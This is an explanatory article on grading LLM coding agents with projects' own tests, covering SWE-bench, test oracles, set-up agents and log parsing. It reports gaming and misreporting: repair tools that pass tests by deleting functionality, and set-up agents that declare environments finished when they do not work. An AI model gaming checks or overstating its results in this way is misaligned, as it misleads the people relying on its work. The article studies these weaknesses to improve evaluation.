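# Grading LLM coding agents with a project's own tests: how it works, where it fails and what can replace it

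## How a project's tests came to grade coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a software project's files, edit them, run commands and react to the output. To compare agents, researchers give them tasks from real projects and count how many each one solves. Most researchers decide whether a task is solved by running tests that the project's own developers wrote.

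A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test for a function that adds two numbers might call it with 2 and 3 and report a failure unless the answer is 5. Developers keep many such tests alongside the program, as its test suite, and rerun them after each change to see whether anything broke. They were doing this long before coding agents existed.

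### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. Software researchers call the second part a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research up to 2012, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of making that distinction for a given input. Tools can generate inputs automatically, but a person usually has to work out what the output should be.

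Sometimes even a person cannot tell whether a program's output is right. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if no oracle exists for them or if working out the right answer is too hard to be practical. The clearest example is a program that computes a number nobody knows. Testers can still check such a program's answers against each other. In an example from the survey, a program's answers for e^0.3 and e^−0.3 should multiply to 1, whatever the correct value of e^0.3 is. Any other product means at least one answer is wrong, but two wrong answers could also multiply to 1.

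Barr and colleagues also define precisely how an oracle can err. Let G be the ground truth, an ideal oracle that is always right, and D the oracle a tester actually has. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). In general, no practical oracle is both sound and complete.

When a test suite serves as the oracle, a failed test shows that the program disagrees with one written expectation, and either the program or the expectation may be wrong. A passed test shows agreement only on the inputs tried, which are usually a tiny share of the possible ones. Sion and April (2026) note in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that the set of programs that pass a given suite is far larger than the set that meet the specification. An agent that stops when the tests pass may therefore have written a program that doesn't meet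 the specification.

### A SWE-bench task from issue to verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, from the history of open-source projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue". A developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed set of edits that the maintainers may merge into the project. Careful developers include new tests with their edits, so the project's history already contains a problem, a solution and a way to check solutions.

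The team collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept as candidates the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. For each candidate, it installed the project as it stood before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. It then applied the developers' code changes, the reference fix ("gold patch" in benchmark papers), and ran the tests again.

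The two runs sort the tests into groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it, so they bear on the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and catch damage to behaviour that already worked. The team discarded candidates that would not install, had no fail-to-pass test, or showed certain naming errors in the first run. Those errors suggest that the tests call a function by a name the reference fix invented, which nobody could guess from the issue. 2,294 tasks remained.

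An agent attempting one of these tasks receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the repository before the fix, which averages some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. The reference fix edits only 33 lines on average. For grading, the benchmark holds back the reference fix, the new tests, and the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Once the agent has edited the code and submitted its change, a program called the harness applies that change and the developers' test files to a clean copy of the repository, runs the tests and records a verdict.

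SWE-bench's *Harness API* defines three outcomes for a task. A task is fully resolved if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests succeed. It is partially resolved if all the pass-to-pass tests succeed but only some of the fail-to-pass tests do. Any other result is a "no". The benchmark's headline score is the percentage of tasks fully resolved, so partially resolved tasks don't count toward it.

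Passing the fail-to-pass tests doesn't strictly prove that an edit solves the issue, and passing the pass-to-pass tests doesn't strictly prove that it has broken nothing unrelated. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a 500-task subset that human screeners had approved, draws both conclusions. Only 40% of the original tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single test is the only evidence that the agent solved the problem. The check for breakage is also incomplete because, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, the harness runs only the test files that the original pull request modified.

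The survey of oracles helps explain what a test verdict is based on. Regression testing, which reruns old tests on new code, assumes that the previous version of a program is right about everything that was not supposed to change. Pass-to-pass tests make the same assumption, while fail-to-pass tests assume that the developers' fix is right about what *was* supposed to change. An agent's code therefore has to agree with both the program before the fix and the developers' fixed version, but only in the behavior the tests check.

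### An example with three tests

Suppose a small library has a function, `split_bill`, that divides a sum in cents among several people. A user opens an issue: splitting 100 cents among 3 people gives 33, 33 and 33, so a cent goes missing, and the shares ought to be as equal as possible and add up to the total. The developers' fix hands out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first person. The harness runs three tests:

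- 100 cents among 3 people must give 34, 33, 33 (fail-to-pass);
- 90 cents among 3 people must give 30, 30, 30 (pass-to-pass);
- a split among 0 people must produce a particular error message (pass-to-pass).

Four agents hand in four changes.

| Agent's change | 100 among 3 | 90 among 3 | 0 people | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hands out leftover cents from the first person on | pass | pass | pass | resolved | yes |
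| B: as A, but deletes the check for 0 people | pass | pass | fail | not resolved | no |
| C: adds one cent to the first share whenever there is a remainder | pass | pass | pass | resolved | no |
| D: hands out leftover cents from the last person back | fail | pass | pass | not resolved | yes |

The tests judge A and B correctly. Change C passes but still loses money, since it splits 101 cents among 3 people as 34, 33 and 33, which is one cent short. This is a false pass, a wrong or incomplete result that the check accepts. Change D returns 33, 33 and 34. It does everything the issue asked for but fails because the developers happened to hand out leftover cents from the other end. This is a false fail, a correct result that the check rejects. In the survey's terms, a false pass is a failure of soundness and a false fail is a failure of completeness.

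Adding tests doesn't fix both problems. A fourth test requiring that 101 cents be split into 34, 34 and 33 would catch C but again reject D. A looser test that checked only that the shares add up to 101 cents would catch C and accept D, but it would also accept a change that charged one person the full 101 cents.

### When the task is only to make the project run

In a second kind of evaluation, the agent sets up a project it has never seen instead of fixing a bug. A set-up agent, such as ExecutionAgent from *You Name It, I Run It* (2024), has to install the right language version and libraries, build the program and get its tests to run. It should not change what the program does.

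A set-up task uses tests to check whether the environment works, whereas a pass in a SWE-bench task is supposed to show that the change is right. Even a failed test can show that the environment works. If a test reports that it expected 34 and got 33, then the program was there, it loaded, and it ran far enough to produce an answer. A test that stops because a library is missing shows that the environment is incomplete. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system for producing coding tasks in bulk, in which one agent tries out possible test commands and separates missing tools, missing modules and wrong paths from genuine test failures. SWE-bench depends on the same distinction when it builds its tasks, since the fail-to-pass tests have to fail once in a working environment before they can count.

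A test verdict on a change is worthless if the environment is broken. OpenAI found that SWE-bench environments were sometimes hard to set up reliably, so tests failed whatever the agent had written, and a good change would count as a false fail. But a working environment is no evidence that a later change is right.

### Why researchers settled on tests

Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were hard for models but had answers that were easy to verify, and coding provides such tasks. Earlier benchmarks such as HumanEval (2021) already graded models by running tests, mostly on self-contained problems that take a few lines to solve. SWE-bench applied the method to whole repositories. Tests also let the agent find its own solution, while a line-by-line comparison would require it to match the reference fix. The benchmark's builders could collect tasks from newer issues with little human work,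 and anyone can rerun the grading using only computer time.

Human judgement costs much more. To screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI engaged 93 software developers and had three of them label each task, and this covered only the tasks, not any agent's answers. Most research groups could not repeat that for every change from every new model. The scores are also used for more than ranking models. In 2024, OpenAI used the benchmark as one of its measures of how far a model could act autonomously, as part of its framework for tracking catastrophic risks.

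### The warning from automated program repair

Before LLM coding agents existed, researchers had tried using tests to decide whether a machine had fixed a bug. In automated program repair, a tool such as GenProg starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It makes many small edits to the program, and if a version passes every test, it reports the bug as fixed. By 2012, GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs.

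Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Most had never actually passed the tests. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not the image it produced. For the PHP language, the harness used the newly patched copy of PHP to run the test script itself, so a bad patch could crash the script and still be recorded as a success. With proper checking, 110 patches passed. Of these, 5 were correct, and they fixed 2 of the 105 defects.

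The 105 patches that passed but were still wrong are more instructive for grading agents. Of the 110 survivors, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program or making it return or exit early. Typically one test exercised a faulty feature and no test needed the feature to work, so removing it made the failure disappear. One patch removed a faulty overflow check in libtiff and reopened a security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. The team then wrote a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, against GenProg's 18, and correct ones for 3. When the researchers repaired the harness, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it eventually produced no patches at all, which is a poor result for a repair tool but the one a grader should want from better tests.

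In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the gap with a second set of tests. They took 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had written for a first programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a model solution. GenProg and a similar tool repaired the programs until they passed the instructor's suite. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the tests in the other suite. Programs that had passed most of their tests before the repair were more likely to get worse than to improve.

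These programs were a couple of dozen lines long, and neither study's error rates carry over to present-day agents. GenProg searched for patches that passed the tests used to judge it and had no other information about the task, while an agent on SWE-bench reads a description of the problem and never sees the grading tests. Hiding the tests makes it harder to tailor a patch to them, but a patch can still pass while getting untested behaviour wrong. The students' own fixes also overfitted the instructor's suite, and the tools did no worse than the students. Program-repair researchers began calling a patch that passes its tests "plausible" and kept "correct" for one that is right. Wang and colleagues also use "plausible" for the changes that SWE-bench counts as solved.

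## Finding and running the tests of an arbitrary project

Before tests can judge an agent's change, someone has to install the project and find its test command, which is the exact command that runs the tests, including its options and working directory. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) reports that the 12 projects in SWE-bench were set up by hand. Doing this for thousands of projects would take too long, so researchers have built set-up agents that try to do it automatically, but even the best still fail on many projects.

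### Why no single command works everywhere

A project's developers choose the tools that run its tests, and their choice depends only partly on the language. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded the tools in 112 versions of popular GitHub projects in nine languages. All the Go projects managed their libraries with Go's standard tool, and all the Rust projects used Rust's. The 13 TypeScript projects were split among npm, pnpm and yarn, and some had more than one of them. Python developers often run tests with pytest, but the web framework Django uses its own script, run with `./runtests.py --parallel=1`.

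The right command still fails if the environment is wrong. In the EnvPilot experiments, the agent failed to build the package manager uv because the Rust compiler was too old. It also failed on the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the video player mpv because of mismatched system libraries, which belong to the operating system rather than to any one language. Other tests need a second program to be running. Flask-MQTT, a Python library for exchanging messages, needs a message broker, a server that passes the messages on. *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that looks only at Python dependencies will miss the broker. Tests may also call outside services that require a password or an access key, which a set-up agent doesn't have.

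Set-up agents usually work inside a container, an isolated Linux system that a program such as Docker creates, so that each project starts clean. This causes trouble when the project's tests start containers themselves. Vergopoulos and colleagues inspected five applications that their agent could not set up. For three of them, the only documented way to run the tests involved Docker containers, which the agent did not support. Containers can also block operations that tests rely on. NASA's Open MCT failed because the container prevented the Chrome browser from starting.

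A repository may also hold several projects with separate builds and tests. Activiti, a Java program for managing business processes, is divided into modules. When one failed to compile, the build stopped and the tests of the remaining modules never ran, although there was an option to continue the build. The tests in the repository of the web framework Nuxt work only after a separate build step.

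Installing a program is harder when the goal is to test it rather than use it, because the developers' version may need a compiler, a testing framework or specially rebuilt libraries that ordinary users don't need. *You Name It, I Run It* asked an LLM to write one general installation script for each of five languages and tried the scripts on 50 projects. The scripts built 29 projects but ran the tests of only 5.

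### Where projects write the command down

The obvious place to look for setup instructions is the README, the introductory text file at the top of a repository. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *BootstrapAgent* that it often explains how to use a package but not how to set it up for development. The instructions for developers may be in a separate file or on a website. Vergopoulos and colleagues had to follow two or more links to find the installation instructions for four of the five applications they inspected.

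Build files are more exact. They list a project's libraries in a form that tools can read, and many define shortcuts for commands. In a JavaScript project, `npm test` runs whatever command the developers stored under the name "test". But a list of libraries seldom includes the system software that the tests also need, and it rarely identifies the smallest command that would confirm a local copy works. A shortcut can also lead to further steps. Two of the five failed applications relied on makefiles, a kind of build file, that referred to several sub-steps.

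The third source is the configuration for continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests a project automatically whenever developers change it. A CI file contains commands that a machine has executed, and developers have a reason to repair it when it stops working. It may also contain information that no other file does. Huang and colleagues' set-up agent, RAT, found in Flask-MQTT's CI file that the project needs a message broker.

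CI files may also depend on passwords, stored files, special hardware or helper containers that exist only on the CI service, or they may repeat the same tests for hours on many versions of a language. Some projects have no CI files. Of the 50 projects in *You Name It, I Run It*, chosen partly because their test results were public, 33 had scripts for both building and testing, 10 had scripts only for building and 7 had neither.

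Vergopoulos and colleagues measured how much each source contributes. Their SetUpAgent gathers documentation, CI files and linked web pages, and an LLM extracts installation and test commands from them. The agent runs the commands in a clean container, gives any errors to the LLM and tries its corrected commands, for up to four rounds. It accepts the result if the LLM judges that the tests ran properly and at least 95% of them pass. The full method succeeded for 44 of 154 Python applications. It succeeded for 33 with only CI files, 15 with only text files, and 11 with every source but no rounds of repair.

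For these applications, CI files were a much better guide than documentation. Most of the applications were well known, though, and less popular ones may have poorer CI files or none. More surprisingly, an agent that could read everything but not correct its mistakes did worse than one that read only the documentation and could try again. It seems that written commands are a good starting point but seldom work unchanged on a clean machine.

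### How ExecutionAgent works

Earlier automated pipelines mostly handled one language and dropped the projects they could not run. The pipeline behind GitBug-Java, a collection of Java bugs, started from 66,042 repositories and executed the tests of 228, according to *You Name It, I Run It*, though such yields can be low for reasons other than failed installations. Vergopoulos and colleagues published the losses at each step for one of their own benchmarks. They began with 8,000 Python packages and excluded 5,623 before trying to install any, for reasons such as an unsuitable licence or the lack of a suitable pull request. SetUpAgent then succeeded for 514 of the remaining 2,377, and 366 repositories reached the finished benchmark. The projects that survive such a process are the easiest to install, and a coding agent's score on them may not carry over to the rest.

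ExecutionAgent, the set-up agent from *You Name It, I Run It*, is meant to handle projects in any language. First, a program identifies the project's main language. An LLM then writes ten guidelines for installing and testing projects in that language, current advice on containers, and a list of places where CI files are usually stored. The researchers call this "meta-prompting", and it saves them from writing and updating advice for every language. ExecutionAgent then looks for CI files in those places, searches the web for instructions on installing the project from source, and has the LLM summarise the relevant files and the top five web pages.

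The agent then works in a loop:

1. The LLM reads its goals, the collected advice and a history of earlier steps. It decides whether to run a command, read a file, write a file or declare the task finished.
2. ExecutionAgent carries out the decision. If a command is still running after five minutes, the LLM can wait longer, type something in or stop the command.
3. If the output is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), another LLM call shortens it to the most relevant information. The result joins the history for the next step.

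An attempt ends after 40 commands. If the project still isn't working, the LLM reviews what went wrong and starts again with those lessons added to its instructions, for at most three attempts.

When the LLM declares the task finished, ExecutionAgent checks that three files exist: one that creates the container, one that installs the project and runs its tests, and one that records how many tests passed, failed or were skipped. For the networking program OpenVPN, the second file prepares and compiles the code, then runs `make check`. These files can exist even if the tests didn't run properly, so the researchers inspected the scripts and results by hand and compared the test counts with the projects' own CI logs.

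ExecutionAgent, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, built 41 of the 50 projects and ran the tests of 33. The projects contained code in 14 languages. ExecutionAgent succeeded with all ten Java projects and had the most trouble with C and C++, whose build processes are less standardised. It succeeded with only 2 of the 9 repositories that include other repositories as submodules. On average, each project took 74 minutes and cost $0.16.

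The researchers compared ExecutionAgent's results with the reference logs by calculating the percentage difference in the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests and averaging the three. If the reference had 100 passing tests and ExecutionAgent got 95, the deviation for passing tests would be 5%. The mean deviation over the 33 projects was 7.5%. For 17 projects the results were identical, and for the other 16 the deviation averaged 15.4%.

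Some projects had much larger gaps than these averages. ExecutionAgent ran 511 tests for the JavaScript runtime Deno, compared with 1,458 in the reference run, yet Deno still counts among the 33. The measure is also a poor guide to how many tests failed wrongly, because a percentage difference from zero is undefined and the reference logs showed failed tests for only four of the 50 projects.

The researchers also tested the agent with parts removed. Without the CI and web hints, it ran the tests of 24 projects instead of 33, although it could presumably still open the CI files itself. Without the loop, it ran the tests of only 5. This agrees with the SetUpAgent result that repeated attempts matter more than having every source at the start. Even with the loop, ExecutionAgent kept trying the administrator command `sudo` where it wasn't available. It also often installed a new version of a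 tool but left the old one as the default, so the same error came back.

### What newer evaluations count as success

By 2026 set-up agents had stronger models and more projects to work on, but their developers did not agree on what counts as running the tests. Some evaluations never ran them. The set-up agent Repo2Run originally stopped once the test tool could list the tests, and the EnvBench benchmark looked for missing imports or compilation errors.

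Chen and colleagues count a set-up as successful if the test program starts, finishes and prints a complete report, even when some tests fail, because a failed test can show that the environment works. For Python projects, Huang and colleagues report the share of unit tests that pass, excluding tests known to be broken in some of the projects. For Java, Rust and JavaScript or TypeScript, they require only that a build or installation command finishes without an error.

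Two further evaluations test whether the environment can distinguish broken code from repaired code. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the tests from a developer's pull request to work as fail-to-pass tests. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same criterion but also requires the agent to write the test script. The agent receives the repository, a description of the problem and the reference fix. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a set-up agent called SpecBuild and reports newer results on Multi-Docker-Eval.

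| Set-up agent | Projects | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 50 popular projects, 14 languages | the tests run, judged by hand | 33 of 50 |
| SetUpAgent | 154 Python applications | at least 95% of tests pass | 44 of 154 |
| EnvPilot | 112 project versions, 9 languages | the test run completes, whatever the results | 84 of 112 |
| RAT, Python | sample from a benchmark of over 2,500 projects | share of valid unit tests that pass | 63.2% |
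| RAT, Rust | sample from the same benchmark | the build completes | 98.7% |
| MEnvAgent | 1,000 tasks, 200 projects, 10 languages | developers' tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 38.4% |
| SpecBuild | 334 tasks, 40 projects, 9 languages | the agent's test script fails before the fix and passes after it | 58.4% |

The rows don't form a ranking. RAT's results for Rust and Python don't show that Rust projects are easier, because the command for Rust, `cargo build`, compiles a program without running its tests. The same agent and model built or installed 68.7% of the JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 41.3% of the Java ones.

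RAT's Python figure also depends heavily on the model and the project. It was measured with DeepSeek-V3, and rose to 86.8% with GPT-5.2 on a sample of 30 projects. RAT's pass rate was 65.4% for projects with less than 500 kilobytes of code and 4.8% for those with more than 5 megabytes. In another comparison, RAT scored highest, at 92.0%, on Python projects that had no tests, where success meant running the program's entry point or passing simple checks that RAT had generated.

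EnvPilot's 75% is easier to interpret because it refers only to complete test runs. An LLM decides whether a complete run took place, and human experts agreed with 98% of the 460 decisions they checked. EnvPilot differs from ExecutionAgent mainly in starting with 667 notes from other projects, each giving a problem, its solution and a command to try. One lesson from the notes is to build a repository like Nuxt's before testing it. Without the notes, EnvPilot succeeded for 62.5% of the project versions. In its best run, 15 of the 25 failures came from wrong versions or from tools it had installed but not activated. ExecutionAgent made much the same mistake with old defaults.

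In MEnvAgent's results, averaged over two models, the tests passed after the reference fix in 49.0% of tasks, but only 38.4% of tasks met the stricter criterion that the tests also fail before it. In about a tenth of tasks, then, the tests passed both with and without the fix. Those environments would be good enough for a developer who only wanted to run the project, but not for a benchmark.

In Fu and colleagues' first results on Multi-Docker-Eval, the best of ten models met the criterion in 37.7% of tasks. On average, agents could not build the container in 36.1% of all tasks. In 18.1% they produced no usable test script, and in 12.7% their script passed on the unrepaired code and so failed to reproduce the problem. Only 2.6% failed later because the finished container lacked something the tests needed. A low score reflects problems with both installation and test writing, though installation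 was the bigger obstacle. Stronger models wrote better scripts but were little better at building containers.

SpecBuild improves on this by trying several ways of installing a project at the same time, for example with different versions of the operating system or the language. While a slow command is running, it also predicts how the command might fail and tests a repair in a parallel copy. With GPT-5.5 it succeeded in 58.4% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for MEnvAgent using the same model. It was faster than MEnvAgent, taking 21 minutes per task instead of 27, but cost $3.12 per task instead of $0.98. In tests with a cheaper model, SpecBuild's planned alternatives succeeded in 30.8% of tasks, compared with 24.8% for five independent copies of a basic agent.

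An agent's claim that it has finished is poor evidence that the environment works. SpecBuild with GPT-5.5 submitted an environment for 74.9% of tasks, and more than a fifth of those environments didn't work. RepoLaunch, an older set-up agent, did far worse when Shi and colleagues ran it with MiMo-V2.5-Pro. It submitted environments for 63.8% of tasks but succeeded in only 14.7% of all tasks. In the original Multi-Docker-Eval results, agents submitted answers for 46.0% of the PHP tasks and succeeded in 27.6% of them. PHP projects use a variety of test frameworks, and the agents often assumed that the tests would run because the libraries had installed successfully.

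Results can depend heavily on the choice of projects and criteria. For example, ExecutionAgent ran the tests of all ten of its Java projects, but Java was among the harder languages on Multi-Docker-Eval. Multi-Docker-Eval used less popular projects and required agents to reproduce a particular bug, whereas ExecutionAgent only had to run the tests of popular projects.

### Dependency decay and drifting results

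Dependency decay can break a working environment even if nobody edits the project. Suppose a project from 2019 lists a library without specifying a version. In 2019, the installer fetched the newest version, and the tests passed. Today the same command fetches a later version. If that version no longer contains a function that the project calls, the tests that depend on it fail.

Incompatible libraries are especially a problem for benchmarks because many benchmark tasks come from older versions of a project. If an incompatible library makes a test fail both before and after the reference fix, the test is useless for grading.

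SetUpAgent's remedy is to choose a Python version with the date of the original issue in mind and tell the installer to ignore any library version released later. In an example from the paper, the cutoff is 11 April 2022. The cutoff applies only to Python libraries, so the same example installs Graphviz, a program for drawing diagrams, through Ubuntu's package manager without a date limit.

MEnvAgent instead looks for an environment that already worked for another version of the same project. If there is none for the exact version, it prefers the closest newer one, on the assumption that newer environments usually support older code. When that assumption fails, the result is dependency decay. In a test on Python projects, MEnvAgent could reuse an old environment unchanged for 25% of tasks, and for 39% when an LLM was allowed to adjust it. Reuse also raised the share of tasks in which the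 tests passed after the fix from 40.5% to 59.0%, so starting from an imperfect old environment often worked better than starting from an empty one.

The project's own code changes too. Developers save their work as commits, which are snapshots with unique identifiers. Anyone who wants to repeat a test run needs to know which commit it used. The script that ExecutionAgent wrote for OpenVPN downloads the latest code without naming a commit, so someone who runs it a year later will test a different version of the program, possibly with different tests. Chen and colleagues criticise ExecutionAgent's set of 50 projects because, without fixed commits, the difficulty of the tasks and the correct test counts drift over time, and a later agent doesn't face the same problems as an earlier one.

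They repeated the experiment by running ExecutionAgent on its original 50 projects, again with GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded for 9 instead of 33. Changes in the projects may explain part of the drop, but the method of judging success also differed, and they ran the agent only once. EnvPilot, using DeepSeek-V3, succeeded for 36 of the 50. Fu and colleagues report 42 for BootstrapAgent, which had to pass only a minimal check of each project, not its whole test suite. These four numbers are hard to compare and don't show how much set-up agents have improved.

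To avoid the problem, Chen and colleagues built AES-Bench, the set of 112 project versions on which they tested EnvPilot. Each entry stores a test command and a commit identifier, which keeps the project's code the same in every run. Results can still vary because an agent has to download libraries and its decisions differ between runs. In three runs with the same settings, EnvPilot succeeded for 84, 78 and 87 of the 112 versions, so a difference of a few percentage points between two agents may be due to chance.

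Saving the finished container fixes much more, because the harness can then run every agent's change with the same libraries and tools. Vergopoulos and colleagues supply such containers with their benchmarks. But the container can't preserve anything outside it, so a test that contacts a website can start failing when the website changes.

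## From test output to a verdict

When a test command finishes, the harness can use its exit code and its log. The exit code is a number that the command returns to the operating system. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means something went wrong. The log is the text that the tests printed as they ran. It has far more detail, but its format is easier for a person to read than for a program to parse.

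### Exit codes and logs

Exit codes show only whether a whole test run passed, but they show it reliably. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a pipeline for building coding tasks automatically, uses them instead of logs for grading. It compared the exit codes of 2,085 test runs with reports read by hand, and the two agreed every time on whether the run had passed.

The test command's exit code doesn't show which tests failed. Suppose a file holds 50 tests, and two of them always fail because they contact a website that no longer exists. The exit code then signals failure before the reference fix, after it, and after any agent's change, so it is useless for grading. A harness that records the result of each test can ignore the two broken tests.

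An exit code also doesn't distinguish between a test that fails and a test suite that never starts. SWE-Factory found 778 cases in which the exit code changed from failure to success after the reference fix was applied. In 60 of these, the tests could not run before the fix. In one, from the Python library attrs, the fix added a function, `to_bool`, that the new tests import. Without the fix, the import failed and the test program stopped before running any of them.

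SWE-bench's harness therefore uses a log parser, a short program that turns the log into a list of tests and their statuses. The harness prints a marker line before and after the test output and gives the text between them to a parser chosen for the project. The basic parser for pytest looks for lines that start with a status word, such as PASSED or FAILED, and takes the next word as the test's name. The harness then looks up the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests by name in the list.

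Other tools need other parsers. Maven, a build tool for Java, doesn't print the names of tests that pass, so the harness has to run each Maven test separately and look for the words BUILD SUCCESS or BUILD FAILURE.

### How a small change in the log alters the verdict

Take the `split_bill` library from the first section, and suppose its test program prints each result as soon as it has one. An agent submits a correct change, and the log looks like this:

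```
PASSED test_split.py::test_leftover_cent
PASSED test_split.py::test_even_split[EUR]
PASSED test_split.py::test_zero_people
```

The table shows what happens to the verdict if the log changes while the agent's code stays the same. The verdict depends on how the harness treats a test that is on its list but missing from the log.

| Log | Missing from the log | Verdict if missing means failed | Verdict if missing means passed |
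|---|---|---|---|
| as above | nothing | resolved | resolved |
| line 2 has `[Currency.EUR]` instead of `[EUR]` | `test_even_split[EUR]` | not resolved | resolved |
| line 3 breaks off at `test_zero_peo` | `test_zero_people` | not resolved | resolved |
| the run crashes after line 1 | the last two tests | not resolved | resolved |

SWE-bench normally counts a missing test as failed, which would reject this correct change three times. Counting a missing test as passed looks better here only because the change is correct. That rule would also accept a change that crashed the program before the first test ran.

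For six JavaScript projects, including Chart.js and ESLint, SWE-bench looks only for reported failures, so a test with no reported failure counts as passed. If the parser finds no results at all, the harness searches the log for a sign that the suite ran, such as a count of completed tests. According to a comment in the code, without this check a browser that failed to launch would make every fail-to-pass test count as solved. A run that crashed halfway could still pass the check, because its log may already contain such a count.

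Test names change in practice. SWE-bench's parser for the plotting library Matplotlib replaces `MouseButton.LEFT` with `1`. Another SWE-bench parser shortens file paths inside test names because a temporary folder's name may differ between runs.

Hand-written parsers also limit which projects a benchmark can include. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that produced 11,133 tasks in 11 languages. It tries fixed parsers first and asks an LLM to write a new one if they fail. To check the new parser, an LLM alters some tests so that they must fail, and the parser has to report those failures. Without this step, the pipeline would have lost about 16% of its tasks.

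LLM-written parsers still need rules for unclear cases. The instructions in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes another large collection of tasks, tell the LLM to use the last result if a test appears more than once, so a test that fails and then passes on an automatic retry counts as passed. The parser must also ignore infrastructure failures that don't belong to a named test, so another part of the harness has to catch them.

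In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 371 cases in which scripts and an LLM judge scored an agent's work differently. They attributed 32.8% of these to a breakdown in the scripts' evaluation process. The sample contained only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often such scripts break down overall.

### Parsing errors in SWE-bench

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how much parsing errors matter. In *UTBoost*, they found that SWE-bench's original parsers, which averaged 23 lines of code, misread many logs, particularly when a result took up more than one line.

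Django's test program can print a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next. In one task, the first line named `test_immutable_content_type` and the second was "Regression for #9362 ... ok". The parser expected the name and the result on the same line, so it recorded a passing test called "Regression for #9362". In another Django task, the parser misread 55 pass-to-pass tests.

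A wrong test name does no harm if the parser produces the same wrong name whenever the test passes. But two tests with the same description would share one entry, and a pass by one could hide a failure by the other. If the parser missed a test when the benchmark's developers made their lists, the harness will never check that test.

Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that searches earlier lines for the real name, then used it to correct the lists. The lists changed for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the benchmark, and 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. With the corrected parser and lists, 64 changes that had been counted as correct on Lite and 79 on Verified turned out to be wrong.

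These false passes came from 44 agents on Lite and 45 on Verified. They average fewer than two per agent and account for less than half a percentage point of the average score. Although more than half of the tasks had faulty lists, the faults seldom changed a verdict.

Small differences can still matter on a close leaderboard. Fixing the parser and adding new tests together changed 18 of the 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified. The leading agent on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the agent that had been second. The study doesn't separate the effect of the parser fix from that of the new tests. It also counts only wrong changes that had passed, not correct changes that the parser had rejected.

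SWE-bench's current Django parser still takes the text before "... ok" as the name of the test. A code comment describes another part of the parser as "very brittle".

### What each kind of failure means

Even a perfect parser leaves the harness to decide what each result means, and the answer depends on the agent's task.

| Outcome | Example | Set-up agent | Agent fixing a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
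| assertion failure | the test expected 34 and got 33 | success: the program ran | failure, if the test is on the list |
| import or configuration error | a library is missing | failure | failure, although the environment may be to blame |
| skip | the test needs a graphics card | usually acceptable | failure for a fail-to-pass test, harmless for a pass-to-pass test |
| crash | the test program runs out of memory | failure | not resolved, whatever the cause |
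| test never discovered | the test program passed over a whole file | failure, but easy to miss | failure, if the test is on the list |

The last column follows SWE-bench's usual rules. An assertion is the line in a test that compares the actual result with the expected one. A set-up agent only has to make the program run, so a failed assertion needn't count against it. But an agent fixing a bug starts with an environment that should already work, so a failed assertion in a listed test is evidence against its change.

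SWE-bench needs two rules for skipped tests because an agent's change could cause the skips. If the harness ignored skipped fail-to-pass tests, a change that made all of them skip would count as a full solution.

The causes of crashes and import errors are harder to identify. When SWE-bench's harness finds no usable results, it searches the log for known error messages. It labels the failure an environment problem if a browser would not launch, memory ran out or the network was unreachable. It labels a missing module, an empty test run or a timeout as ambiguous, presumably because the agent's change could also have caused it. These labels are only for people investigating the failure. The task still counts as unresolved, so a broken environment can lower an agent's score even when the harness has detected the problem.

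### Four checks on a test run

SWE-Bench++ has an LLM check the log before the pipeline accepts an environment. The LLM makes four checks:

1. **Integrity of the run.** The test program must start and finish without crashing or stopping early.
2. **Completeness of the output.** The log must name individual tests, because the parser can't work without names.
3. **Scope.** The run must cover all the intended tests, not stop quietly after an error in one module.
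4. **Type of failure.** Wrong answers, missing passwords and unsuitable hardware are acceptable. Missing libraries, crashes in the build tools and syntax errors in the test harness are not.

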